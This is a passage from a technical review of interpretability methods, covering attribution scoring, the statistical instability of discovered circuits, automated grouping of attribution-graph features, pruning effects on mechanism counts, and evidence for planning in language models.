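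$$\Delta_e L = (e_{corr} - e_{clean})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}}$$

This assumes the output changes linearly between the two values, which is often false. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores matched exact patching only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to overstate effects by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A method can rank edges well enough to find a circuit while getting the size of each effect wrong. Good circuit recovery is therefore less reassuring for counting, because a rule such as "the edge is active if its score exceeds 0.1" depends on the size.

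EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients taken at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a network's output to its inputs. If $a^0$ and $a^K$ are an activation's values on the corrupted and clean inputs, and $x^k$ is the input $k/K$ of the way between them, the score is

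$$I_{IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

with $M$ as the output measure. With one step, this is the same as EAP. Two steps still gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than, but every larger number that the researchers tried gave similarly high faithfulness, and they settled on five. EAP-IG's scores are not accurate approximations of exact patching either. Its case rests on the faithfulness of the circuits it finds.

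### The circuit as a statistical estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, spell out what the averaging is meant to measure. For each edge, the target is the expected effect over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of clean and corrupted pairs:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[S_e(x, x')]$$

The researcher's dataset is a sample from $\mathcal{D}$, so the average score is an estimate of $\mu_e$. The circuit is built from those averages, so it is also an estimate and should come with some indication of how much it would change with a different sample of prompts.

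Méloux and colleagues first measured how much the score of every edge in GPT-2 Small varies between prompts. They used the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. With exact scores, the CV was often close to 0.5. With EAP's approximate scores for the same edges, it often exceeded 1, so much of the variation in EAP scores comes from the approximation and not from the model.

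They then measured the effect on whole circuits with a bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error from a single dataset. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and reran the EAP-IG search on each. The models were GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and the tasks were Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which measures overlap, and computed each circuit's error, the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the model's.

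| Source of the new data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap from the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges, so resampling from the same prompts would change more than a quarter of a typical circuit's edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

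The rows of the table are not fully comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests share, the mean Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, a wider gap than in the table. Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changes a circuit more than rewriting them. Méloux and colleagues interpret this to mean that the general mechanism survives rewording while individual edges vary with the sample. But the datasets may also differ in some other way. Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits had an error of 0.66 in the bootstrap and 0.15 on newly generated data, and resampling alone would not normally cause such a large difference.

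Some of the circuits are also inaccurate or very small. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two-thirds of prompts is a poor account of the task, so its instability matters less. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 Small's circuits had a Jaccard index of 1.00, but in a related test most of the search settings returned a circuit with only one edge. A small difference can also lower the index sharply. Two eight-edge circuits that share seven edges have an index of 7/9, or 0.78, which is below the suggested threshold. The instability of the Greater-Than circuits in the two Llama models is harder to dismiss, because their errors were only 0.21 and they still overlapped by just 0.42 and 0.33.

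The averages should be fairly steady in a large dataset. The standard error of a mean, as a share of the mean, is the CV divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With a CV of 0.5 and 1,000 independent prompts, it is 1.6%. Most of the instability comes from the cut-off in step 4, because many edges have similar averages and a small change can replace one edge in the circuit with another. Reporting the averages with their standard errors, instead of applying a cut-off, would lose less information.

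The choice of settings can change the circuit as much as the choice of data can. Méloux and colleagues built 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small while varying the data, the scoring method and other settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. These figures measure agreement across analyses rather than prevalence across prompts, so an edge that appears in 90% of the circuits might still matter on only a minority of prompts.

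### A score that varies less

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that part of this instability comes from the formula in EAP-IG. As the input moves from corrupted to clean, an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved during that step:

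$$I_{Cond} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. EAP-IG scores it as $1 \times (1+5)/2 = 3$. CEAP scores it as $1 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.4$. CEAP's score is closer to the activation's real contribution because the gradient was 5 only while the activation rose by 0.1.

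Wu and colleagues also prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, their score is always largest for the branch that changes the output most when patched. EAP-IG's score lacks this property. Transformers are not simple sums, so the proof does not guarantee that the score ranks their edges correctly. But each component of a transformer does add its output to the model's vectors, so a scoring rule should at least work on plain sums.

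The experiments comparing CEAP with EAP-IG used four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000. For each method, a circuit was built from each set, and all six pairs of circuits were compared. This was done for the same three tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from CEAP overlapped as much as or more than those from EAP-IG, and were about as faithful.

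This is good evidence that a better score removes some of the noise. It does not show how far CEAP would raise the bootstrap figure of 0.561, because Wu and colleagues used different models and sampled without replacement. They also analysed each phrasing of a task separately, because they had found that different phrasings bring out different circuits. A better score also cannot remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact effects, because that variation reflects real differences in how the model handles each prompt.

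### Why a mean is not a frequency

Features with the same $\mu_e$ can differ in prevalence, so even a perfect estimate of $\mu_e$ would not measure prevalence. Suppose feature A scores 1 on each of four prompts, while feature B scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other three. Both have a mean of 1, so ranking by mean treats them as equally important, even though A matters on all four prompts and B on only one.

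The pooling tool in *Circuit-Diff* can tell them apart. It combines a feature's scores $\Phi(p)$ on $m$ phrasings with a power mean:

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

An exponent $\rho$ of 1 gives the ordinary mean. The tool offers $\rho = 1/2$, labelled "breadth" because it favours features that recur across phrasings, and $\rho = 2$, labelled "peak" because it favours features with a strong effect on at least one phrasing.

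| | Scores on four prompts | Breadth ($\rho = 1/2$) | Mean ($\rho = 1$) | Peak ($\rho = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

For B, the breadth score is $(2/4)^2 = 0.25$ and the peak score is $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$. The breadth score happens to equal the share of prompts on which B is active, but it is not a frequency because it also depends on the size of B's score. If B's one nonzero score were 8 instead of 4, the breadth score would double to 0.5, although B would still be active on one prompt in four. *Circuit-Diff* releases this tool without evaluating it.

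The mean and the peak score together do place a limit on the frequency. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the share of prompts on which a score is not zero is at least the square of the mean divided by the square of the peak score. For B this is $1/4$, exactly the right answer. The same limit can be written with the CV:

$$\Pr[S_e \neq 0] \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1 + CV^2}$$

An edge with a CV of 0.5, like many in the exact measurements on GPT-2 Small, must therefore have some effect on at least 80% of the prompts. This gives the one-circuit view some support on narrow tasks, where the prompts are very similar. The 80% minimum is weak evidence, though, because it counts even tiny effects. Noisy scores also lower the minimum. EAP gives the same edges a CV of more than 1, which reduces the guaranteed share of prompts to less than 50%.

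Averaging can also hide an edge's effect completely. Wu and colleagues describe a common procedure in which the researcher averages the signed scores for each edge, then keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. An edge that raises the output measure by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has a mean score of zero, so this procedure drops it from the circuit despite its large effect on every prompt. Syed and colleagues average the absolute values of the scores, which prevents this cancellation.

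In an early method, *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) build a separate graph for each prediction and use the same graphs to produce both an average and a count. The method starts from the vector that produces the prediction and works backwards. Each vector in the model is a sum of contributions from earlier components, and the method rates each contribution by how close it is to the total. It keeps contributions rated above a threshold and repeats the process for the vectors they came from. This requires no corrupted prompts, so it works on any text.

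Ferrando and Voita used these graphs to compute the share of predictions in which each attention head appears. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, the heads from the known circuit appeared often, but several heads outside it appeared almost every time. Those outside heads were just as common on contrasting prompts that did not involve the task. Comparing clean and corrupted prompts cancels out such general-purpose heads, so a circuit found that way can leave out components that are active on every prompt.

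They also averaged each head's importance in Llama 2-7B over 1,000 sentences from each of several kinds of text. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on general web text, so an average over web text alone would have given no reason to examine them. Both the averages and the counts are limited because they measure closeness to the total, which is not the same as a causal effect on the answer.

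Wu and colleagues show why counting the prompts on which a dataset-level circuit is faithful is an unreliable way to estimate how often the circuit is active. Faithfulness is a ratio whose denominator is the difference in the full model's output measure between the clean and corrupted prompts. If that difference is close to zero, a small gap between circuit and model produces an enormous ratio. On one subject-verb prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but rose to around 80 when Wu and colleagues allowed more edges. Most of the extreme values came from prompts like this. A count based on the ratio would treat the circuit as absent on these prompts, even though the actual gap in output may be small.

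### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what averaging does when a dataset is known to contain two mechanisms. Their tasks were addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, in which the model has to remember which object goes with which container. For example, a prompt places a medicine in one lettered box and a rose in another, and the model has to name what one of the boxes holds. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find one circuit from 600 addition prompts, another from 600 entity-binding prompts, and a third from 300 of each. They kept the top 5% of the model's edges in each circuit and tested it on 200 new prompts from each task.

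| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, which is good evidence that the model handles the two tasks differently. But the mixed circuit does well on both, so someone who saw only its faithfulness scores could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism for the whole dataset.

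Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly the two single-task circuits joined together, rather than a new mechanism that serves both tasks.

The circuit's size probably makes this easier. The model has about a million edges, so the top 5% is around 50,000, which is more than enough for two mechanisms. ACDC's circuit for Greater-Than kept only 0.2% of GPT-2 Small's edges, and a limit that tight might force a search to favour one task.

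The result also depends on how the researcher scores the edges. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for this pair had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. With EAP-IG, mixed circuits stayed reasonably faithful to both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tried, with no score below 0.46. Exact patching on GPT-2 Small gave a similar result for the one pair they tested.

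They also varied the proportions of the mixture, combining IOI in GPT-2 Small with a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of names. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found from IOI prompts alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful. A circuit this faithful on IOI could therefore come from a dataset where the IOI mechanism is active on fewer than half the prompts or on all of them.

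## Tracing every prompt and counting the graphs that contain a mechanism

Keeping a separate graph for each prompt preserves information that averaging across prompts would lose. Each prompt may then have its own circuit, and a mechanism's prevalence is the share of graphs that contain it. The hard part is deciding whether a graph contains the mechanism, because two graphs of the same mechanism may share hardly any nodes.

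### Matching graphs feature by feature

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced 50 questions about state capitals one by one in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the model's own MLP neurons instead of learned features. The graph for the question about Dallas had 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

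They then took the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group and scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on every question in the dataset. On most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The test worked because the same neuron has the same role on many questions. It would not work for the "Texas" neurons, because a question about Oakland depends on neurons for California.

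Direct matching works best when the prompts are nearly identical. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word, such as "please" or an insult, to a question and compared the features in the resulting graphs. They called the quarter of features whose activation varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". These labels are useful for studying what an added word changes, but the 25% share of core features follows from the definition, so it isn't a finding about the model.

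Even rephrasing a question makes attribution graphs hard to compare, because the tokens move to new positions and each node is a feature at one position. *Circuit-Diff* therefore ignores position and adds up all the nodes for the same feature.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) counts individual features across graphs that trace the inputs to a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as sentiment in the model's activations. For each concept, the paper pools the graphs of 100 prompts and finds that the features that best predict the probe's output appear 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Their prevalence depends on how often a random feature appears. If it appears in 1% of graphs, the top features appear in 6% to 21% of them, and if it appears in 4%, they appear in 24% to 84%. Most of each graph differs from prompt to prompt, but a small part is shared. The sharing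 was strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where a few features tied to particular words recur.

Graphs for different states lack such a common vocabulary, so someone first has to group their features into supernodes. Doing this by hand takes one to two hours per graph, so counting over hundreds of prompts depends on automating it.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues give the job to a language model. For each feature in a graph, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads five passages that activate the feature, along with the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It writes a short description, keeping features that represent a thing ("Texas") apart from those that push the model to name it ("say Texas"). It then groups the descriptions in three passes:

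1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It sorts the remaining features into those groups in batches of 50, occasionally adding a group and leaving irrelevant features out.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups with no bearing on the prompt.

At each pass, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, but not a feature's layer, position in the prompt or connections to other features.

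Patel and colleagues compared these automatic groups with human-made groups for 15 graphs. They gave a language model the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and asked which of the ten belonged to the group. It chose correctly 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% for automatic groups of similar size and 22% for random groups.

Their arithmetic test shows that groups can score well on this measure without revealing the mechanism. They ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts. For addition, earlier work on other models had found separate routes for the exact last digit and the rough size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, and most of the others named digits or symbols in the question. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups were coherent enough to score 87% on the same ten-way test. Anyone who used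 these labels to count arithmetic steps would get a prevalence close to zero whatever the model was doing.

### Grouping features by their inputs and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do in the graphs and uses a language model only to describe the finished groups. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes two lists of numbers. The first, the input attribution, is how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second, the output contribution, is how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the most likely next tokens.

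Two neurons are similar if both lists match. Let $u_{ij}^{(c)}$ be the cosine similarity between the input attributions of neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, and let $v_{ij}^{(c)}$ be the same for their output contributions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are exact opposites. With $C_{ij}$ as the set of prompts whose graphs contain both neurons, and $[z]_+$ as $z$ with negative values set to zero, the overall similarity is

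$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,[u_{ij}^{(c)}]_+\,[v_{ij}^{(c)}]_+}{[u_{ij}^{(c)}]_+ + [v_{ij}^{(c)}]_+}$$

If the two neurons never appear in the same graph, $S_{ij}$ is zero.

The fraction is a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both similarities are high. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, say with similarities of 0.9 and −0.8, score zero. If they were grouped together, their effects would partly cancel when a researcher amplified or suppressed the group. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals questions.

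Arora and colleagues run this once over the whole dataset, so all the graphs share one set of groups, and a researcher can look up which graphs contain a given group without comparing names. But neurons for different states seldom appear in the same graph, so the formula gives them little or no direct similarity, and they end up in separate groups such as "Dallas Texas", "Los Angeles California" and "Georgia Savannah". To count how often the model recalls a state, someone still has to decide that these groups play the same role.

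Some groups do recur. For example, a group labeled "capital city first token" appears in all three graphs for which Arora and colleagues list every group's effect. When they set its neurons to zero, the probability of the state's name rose to between 87% and 97% on all three questions. For Texas and California, the state's name replaced the correct capital as the top answer. "Georgia" was already the top answer, at about 63%, and rose to 96.5%. This is good evidence that the group has the same role on all three questions.

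Other groups appear in a graph without noticeably affecting the output. The Dallas graph includes a "Hawaii Hilo" group, but setting it to zero leaves the probability of "Austin" unchanged at 96.5%. Counting every graph that contains this group would wrongly include the Dallas prompt among those where the model uses its knowledge of Hawaii.

### Grouping features by their responses to test prompts

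Probe prompting sorts features by how they respond when the wording changes. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) have a language model pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five test prompts about them in a similar style. They run these through Gemma-2-2B and record which token activates each feature most strongly.

One feature in the Dallas graph shows why this helps. On the original prompt, it is most active on the word "is", so it could be a detector for that word. On the test prompts, it peaks on "is", "as" and "the", often just before the word "capital". The method therefore labels it "Say (capital)".

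Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles:

- It detects one specific word if its strongest token is the same on at least 80% of the test prompts.
- It promotes an upcoming word if it peaks on function words such as "is" and sits in layer 7 or later.
- It represents a relationship if its activity is spread over the whole prompt.
- It represents a broader concept if it peaks on several related words.

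Features with the same role and name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, this rule put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while a human annotator had put 21 features into five. The rules are easy to inspect, but Birardi and Paulo tuned the cut-offs on a few pilot graphs and did not measure how much changing them would alter the groups.

They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For each of the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for that state's question and amplified those from the Dallas graph. The model switched to "Austin" in 40 of the 49 cases with the automatic groups, 38 with the human annotator's Dallas groups and none with random features. Over all 2,450 pairs of states, the switch worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features.

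This is strong evidence that the labels pick out relevant features, but the 72.8% success rate doesn't measure how often the model uses the two-step mechanism. Birardi and Paulo searched for the best strength and counted a switch as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups produced it. Amplifying the features for "Austin" alone can change the answer without the model recalling Texas. The success rate also fell to 41.7% for questions about the founders of companies and 18.9% for questions about painters. Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the groups, the graphs or the transcoder caused those failures.

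### The middle step in 100 capital questions

The capitals test by Patel and colleagues comes closest to counting a mechanism over traced graphs. They wrote 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", 50 with a U.S. state as the middle step and 50 with another country. They traced each prompt in Gemma-2-2B, pruned the graph to its 40 to 80 most influential nodes, and ran the three grouping passes.

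They then searched the group names for the expected state or country. They removed false matches by hand and added matches the search had missed, such as "Portuguese" for Portugal. A person also examined the graphs where the pipeline had found no group for the middle step.

| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| The pipeline found a group for the middle step | 97 |
| The graph had features for it, but the pipeline did not group them | 2 |
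| The pruned graph had no such features | 1 |

Patel and colleagues use the result to test their pipeline. The relevant rate for that test is 97 out of the 99 graphs that had something to find, or 98%. The better estimate of how often the features for the middle step appear in the graph is 99 out of 100.

Patel and colleagues tested whether the groups affect the model's answers by changing the groups' activations. Setting a group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. Including the wrong answers is a strength, because the model can recall the right state and still fail to name its capital.

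The test has no prompts without a middle step. Every one of the 100 asks about a state or country that it does not name, so a detector that always returned "present" would have scored 100. The 97 therefore says nothing about how often the pipeline would find a middle step that the model did not use. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- The name "Dallas" may activate Texas features whatever the question is. A prompt such as "The first mayor of Dallas was" would help to test this.
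- GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the likely answers, and it surely knows that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions tell it to take group names from the feature descriptions, but it might still read "Texas" into a vague one.

The suppression test reduces both concerns on the capitals prompts. On a control prompt, suppressing a Texas group that was merely present should have little effect on the answer. A better detector would therefore require both a group for the middle step and a clear drop in the answer's probability when a researcher suppresses that group. Patel and colleagues ran both tests but used only the first in their count.

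The result also depends on the units in the graph. When Patel and colleagues repeated the process with Gemma's MLP neurons in place of transcoder features, the pipeline grouped 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features. On a prompt about Burlington, it found a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons. The detected prevalence of a mechanism could therefore differ between the two versions even though the prompts and the model's computation are the same.

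### A middle step does not rule out a shortcut

Finding the middle step in a graph does not show that the model's answer depended on it. A two-step route and a direct shortcut from the city to the capital can operate at the same time, as the original Dallas case showed. Patel and colleagues counted groups and ignored the edges between them, so they would count the mechanism as "found" whether Texas contributed nearly everything to the answer or the shortcut contributed most of it.

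The effects that Arora and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct suggest how much the balance could vary. They set the group for the relevant city and state to zero on three questions:

| Correct answer | Group set to zero | Its probability before | Its probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Dallas Texas | 96.5% | 52.7% |
| Sacramento | Los Angeles California | about 94% | 89.1% |
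| Atlanta | Georgia Savannah | about 34% | 5.5% |

The starting values for Sacramento and Atlanta are approximate. They come from tests in which Arora and colleagues removed groups that had almost no effect.

All three graphs contain a group for the state, so a count of graphs would give 100%. But removing that group eliminates most of the probability of "Atlanta", less than half of the probability of "Austin" and very little of the probability of "Sacramento". The remaining probability could come from a shortcut, or from other neurons that represent the state but were put in a different group or fell below the tracing threshold. These groups also combine the city with the state, so the test can't separate the first step from the second. The test does show that a yes-or-no count misses large differences in how much the answer depends on the detected group.

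One remedy would be to report, for each prompt, the share of influence on the answer that passes through the middle step. A researcher could then count the graphs where this share is above a threshold such as one half, and publish the full distribution for readers who prefer a different threshold.

### A search through 1,000 Wikipedia graphs

Tracing many prompts gives a frequency only if the researcher applies the same detector to all of them. Patel and colleagues also traced and annotated 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, half of them with the preceding sentence for context. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, then rated every graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, such as whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The team used the ratings to select ten graphs for a person to review, and the reviewer found two of them interesting.

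In one example, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and Gemma-2-2B predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model named a river when it continued writing. In the other example, the model was about to name an Academy Award category, and the graph had separate groups for several possible categories.

These are good leads, but two in 1,000 is not the prevalence of any particular mechanism. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so the number of interesting ones that GPT-5.4 missed is unknown. "Interesting" also covers many unrelated mechanisms, and the search favours rare ones, because a mechanism that appeared in every graph would soon stop being surprising.

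Patel and colleagues also did not sample the Wikipedia sentences at random. They kept only positions where the model's top prediction was the actual next word, had a probability of at most 80%, and was neither a common function word nor a word fragment. Only a few percent of the candidate positions passed. These filters suit a search for interesting examples because they remove easy predictions and mistakes. A frequency measured on the remaining positions would apply only to moderately confident, correct predictions of content words.

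A researcher could still count how many of the 1,000 graphs contain a particular mechanism, but would have to define the mechanism in advance, apply the same rule to every graph, and check a random selection of the graphs marked "absent" as well as those marked "present".

### How the pruning threshold changes the count

The one capitals prompt with no middle step in its pruned graph could have had those features in the full graph, but too weak to be kept. Pruning usually ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the strongest until they account for a set share of the total. At the threshold of 0.4 that Patel and colleagues used for the capitals test, 40 to 80 nodes remain. At 0.7, which they used for the comparison with human annotators, about 585 features remain, and a weak middle step is much more likely to be among them.

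Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much this choice matters by pruning the same graph in several ways. The stability of an edge $e$ is the share of $B$ pruning settings that keep it:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[e \in E^{(b)}]$$

where $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that remain under setting $b$. Parekh pruned one graph from Gemma-2-2B with three pairs of thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges:

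| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges kept | Influence on the output retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 625 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6,917 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 25,478 | 93% |

The largest graph has about 40 times as many edges as the smallest. Only 2.5% of edges appear at every setting, and about 73% appear only in the largest graph. A detector that looks for a particular edge could therefore report it as present or absent on the same prompt, depending on a setting unrelated to the model.

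Stability across three settings adds little information, because each smaller graph is contained in the next. The edges that remain under all three settings are just the edges of the smallest graph, so calling them a consensus overstates their support. Parekh also tried a grid of 25 settings, which gives a finer measure of stability. In that test, 180 edges remained under every setting and 1,588 under at least half.

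More stable edges tend to be more influential, but dropping the rest would discard much of the total influence. In the run with three settings, the edges that survived in all three carried 47% of the influence, and 6,214 less stable edges carried 45%. A real second route, such as a shortcut, could easily be among the less stable edges.

Parekh says that stability measures agreement between settings, not causal correctness. To test causal importance, Parekh disrupted the model's activations on 20 prompts and then restored some of the activations. On 17 of the prompts, restoring positions from the stable part of the graph helped the correct answer more than restoring matched positions elsewhere. With a different kind of disruption, it did so on 13, which could easily be chance.

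A mechanism with several steps is more fragile than any one of its edges, since a single missing edge breaks the path. If a path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" has edges with stabilities of 1 and 1/3, the whole path appears in at most a third of the settings. A detector that checks only for the Texas group would still mark the mechanism as present wherever that group remains in the graph.

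The same measure can connect pruning to prevalence. Let $s_i(M)$ be the share of settings in which the whole mechanism $M$ appears on the $i$th of $N$ prompts, and let $\hat{p}_b$ be its prevalence across prompts under setting $b$. Both averages count the same appearances, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(M) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \hat{p}_b$$

An average of 50% across the pruning settings could mean that half of the prompts show the mechanism at every setting, or that $\hat{p}_b$ jumps from 0% to 100% as the pruning becomes less strict, because every prompt shows the mechanism in the larger graphs and none does in the smaller ones. Publishing the prevalence at each setting lets readers distinguish these cases, and it takes little extra work because all the settings can reuse the same original graphs.

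## Whether planning found in one poem holds for other prompts and models

Counting a mechanism over hundreds of graphs is slow, and the result can depend on settings such as the pruning threshold. Some researchers prefer to study one prompt closely and count later, a choice Lindsey and colleagues defend. Their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet is a good test of whether a single finding generalizes, because four later studies looked for the same kind of planning in other models.

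### The case for studying one prompt

One well-tested example of planning is enough to refute the claim that language models never look beyond the next word, and a larger sample adds nothing to the refutation. Showing that a mechanism is absent is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their tools would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because the tools could easily have missed it.

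Their main argument is that simple tools such as probes can test a hypothesis once someone has thought of it, but they expect that thinking of it will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable. The couplet supports this argument, because they expected the model to improvise the last word by combining features for the rhyme with features for the subject, but found that it had planned the word in advance.

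"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also compares its work to biology, where the microscope revealed cells for the first time and descriptive work led to many conceptual advances. The comparison is a fair defence of starting with observation. But biologists could tell which early observations were typical only after they had examined many other organisms.

### The rabbit couplet

In this debate, a model plans if it chooses a word before reaching it and that choice affects the words leading up to it. A model that improvises instead chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

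Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the circuit behind the word "rabbit" and found much of it on the newline token between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. A second graph, traced from the word "like", contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. This suggests that the model was already choosing words that would lead to "rabbit".

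Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the middle of the line as well as its ending. They also suppressed both candidates and switched on a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the newline, but not at any other token they tried.

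Finally, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence that the newline can carry a plan in many poems. It does not show how often the model plans on its own, because the researchers supplied these plans. They found features for a planned word in about half the poems, and this rough figure is still the closest estimate of that frequency.

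### A detector for planning

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a rule that can be applied to other prompts. They use SAE features to check whether a model about to write the token $y_n$ is already planning a later token $y_m$. A feature has to pass two tests.

The first test is future-token encoding. The researchers convert the decoder vector $W_l[f]$ of feature $f$ in layer $l$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature passes if $y_m$ is among the highest-scoring tokens (the top ten in their examples).

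The second is precursor influence. The researchers subtract a multiple of the same vector from the model's activations $x$ at an earlier position $t$:

$$x_{l,t} \;\rightarrow\; x_{l,t} - \alpha\, W_l[f]$$

They then let the model write the rest again. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears from the output. The results lead to four labels:

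- **Planning:** the feature passes both tests for a token that is not in the prompt.
- **Improvisation:** the feature encodes a later token but affects the output only immediately before that token.
- **Neither:** the feature encodes no later token.
- **Can't say:** the later token already appears in the prompt, or suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense.

Testing every feature at every position would take millions of runs per prompt, so the researchers start from the features that account for the next token and suppress related features together.

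One of their examples is a program that sorts a list of pairs by the second item. After `sorted(marks`, the model writes a comma and then `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature that is active on the word "sorted" promotes the later token "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test.

This fits a plan to sort by item 1, but the second test is easier to pass here than it looks. Once the model closes the bracket, it leaves out the rest of the expression, including the "1", so the second and third conditions follow almost automatically from the first. Suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would show how often a feature passes by accident.

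### Gemma-2-2B on the same couplet and on 60 programs

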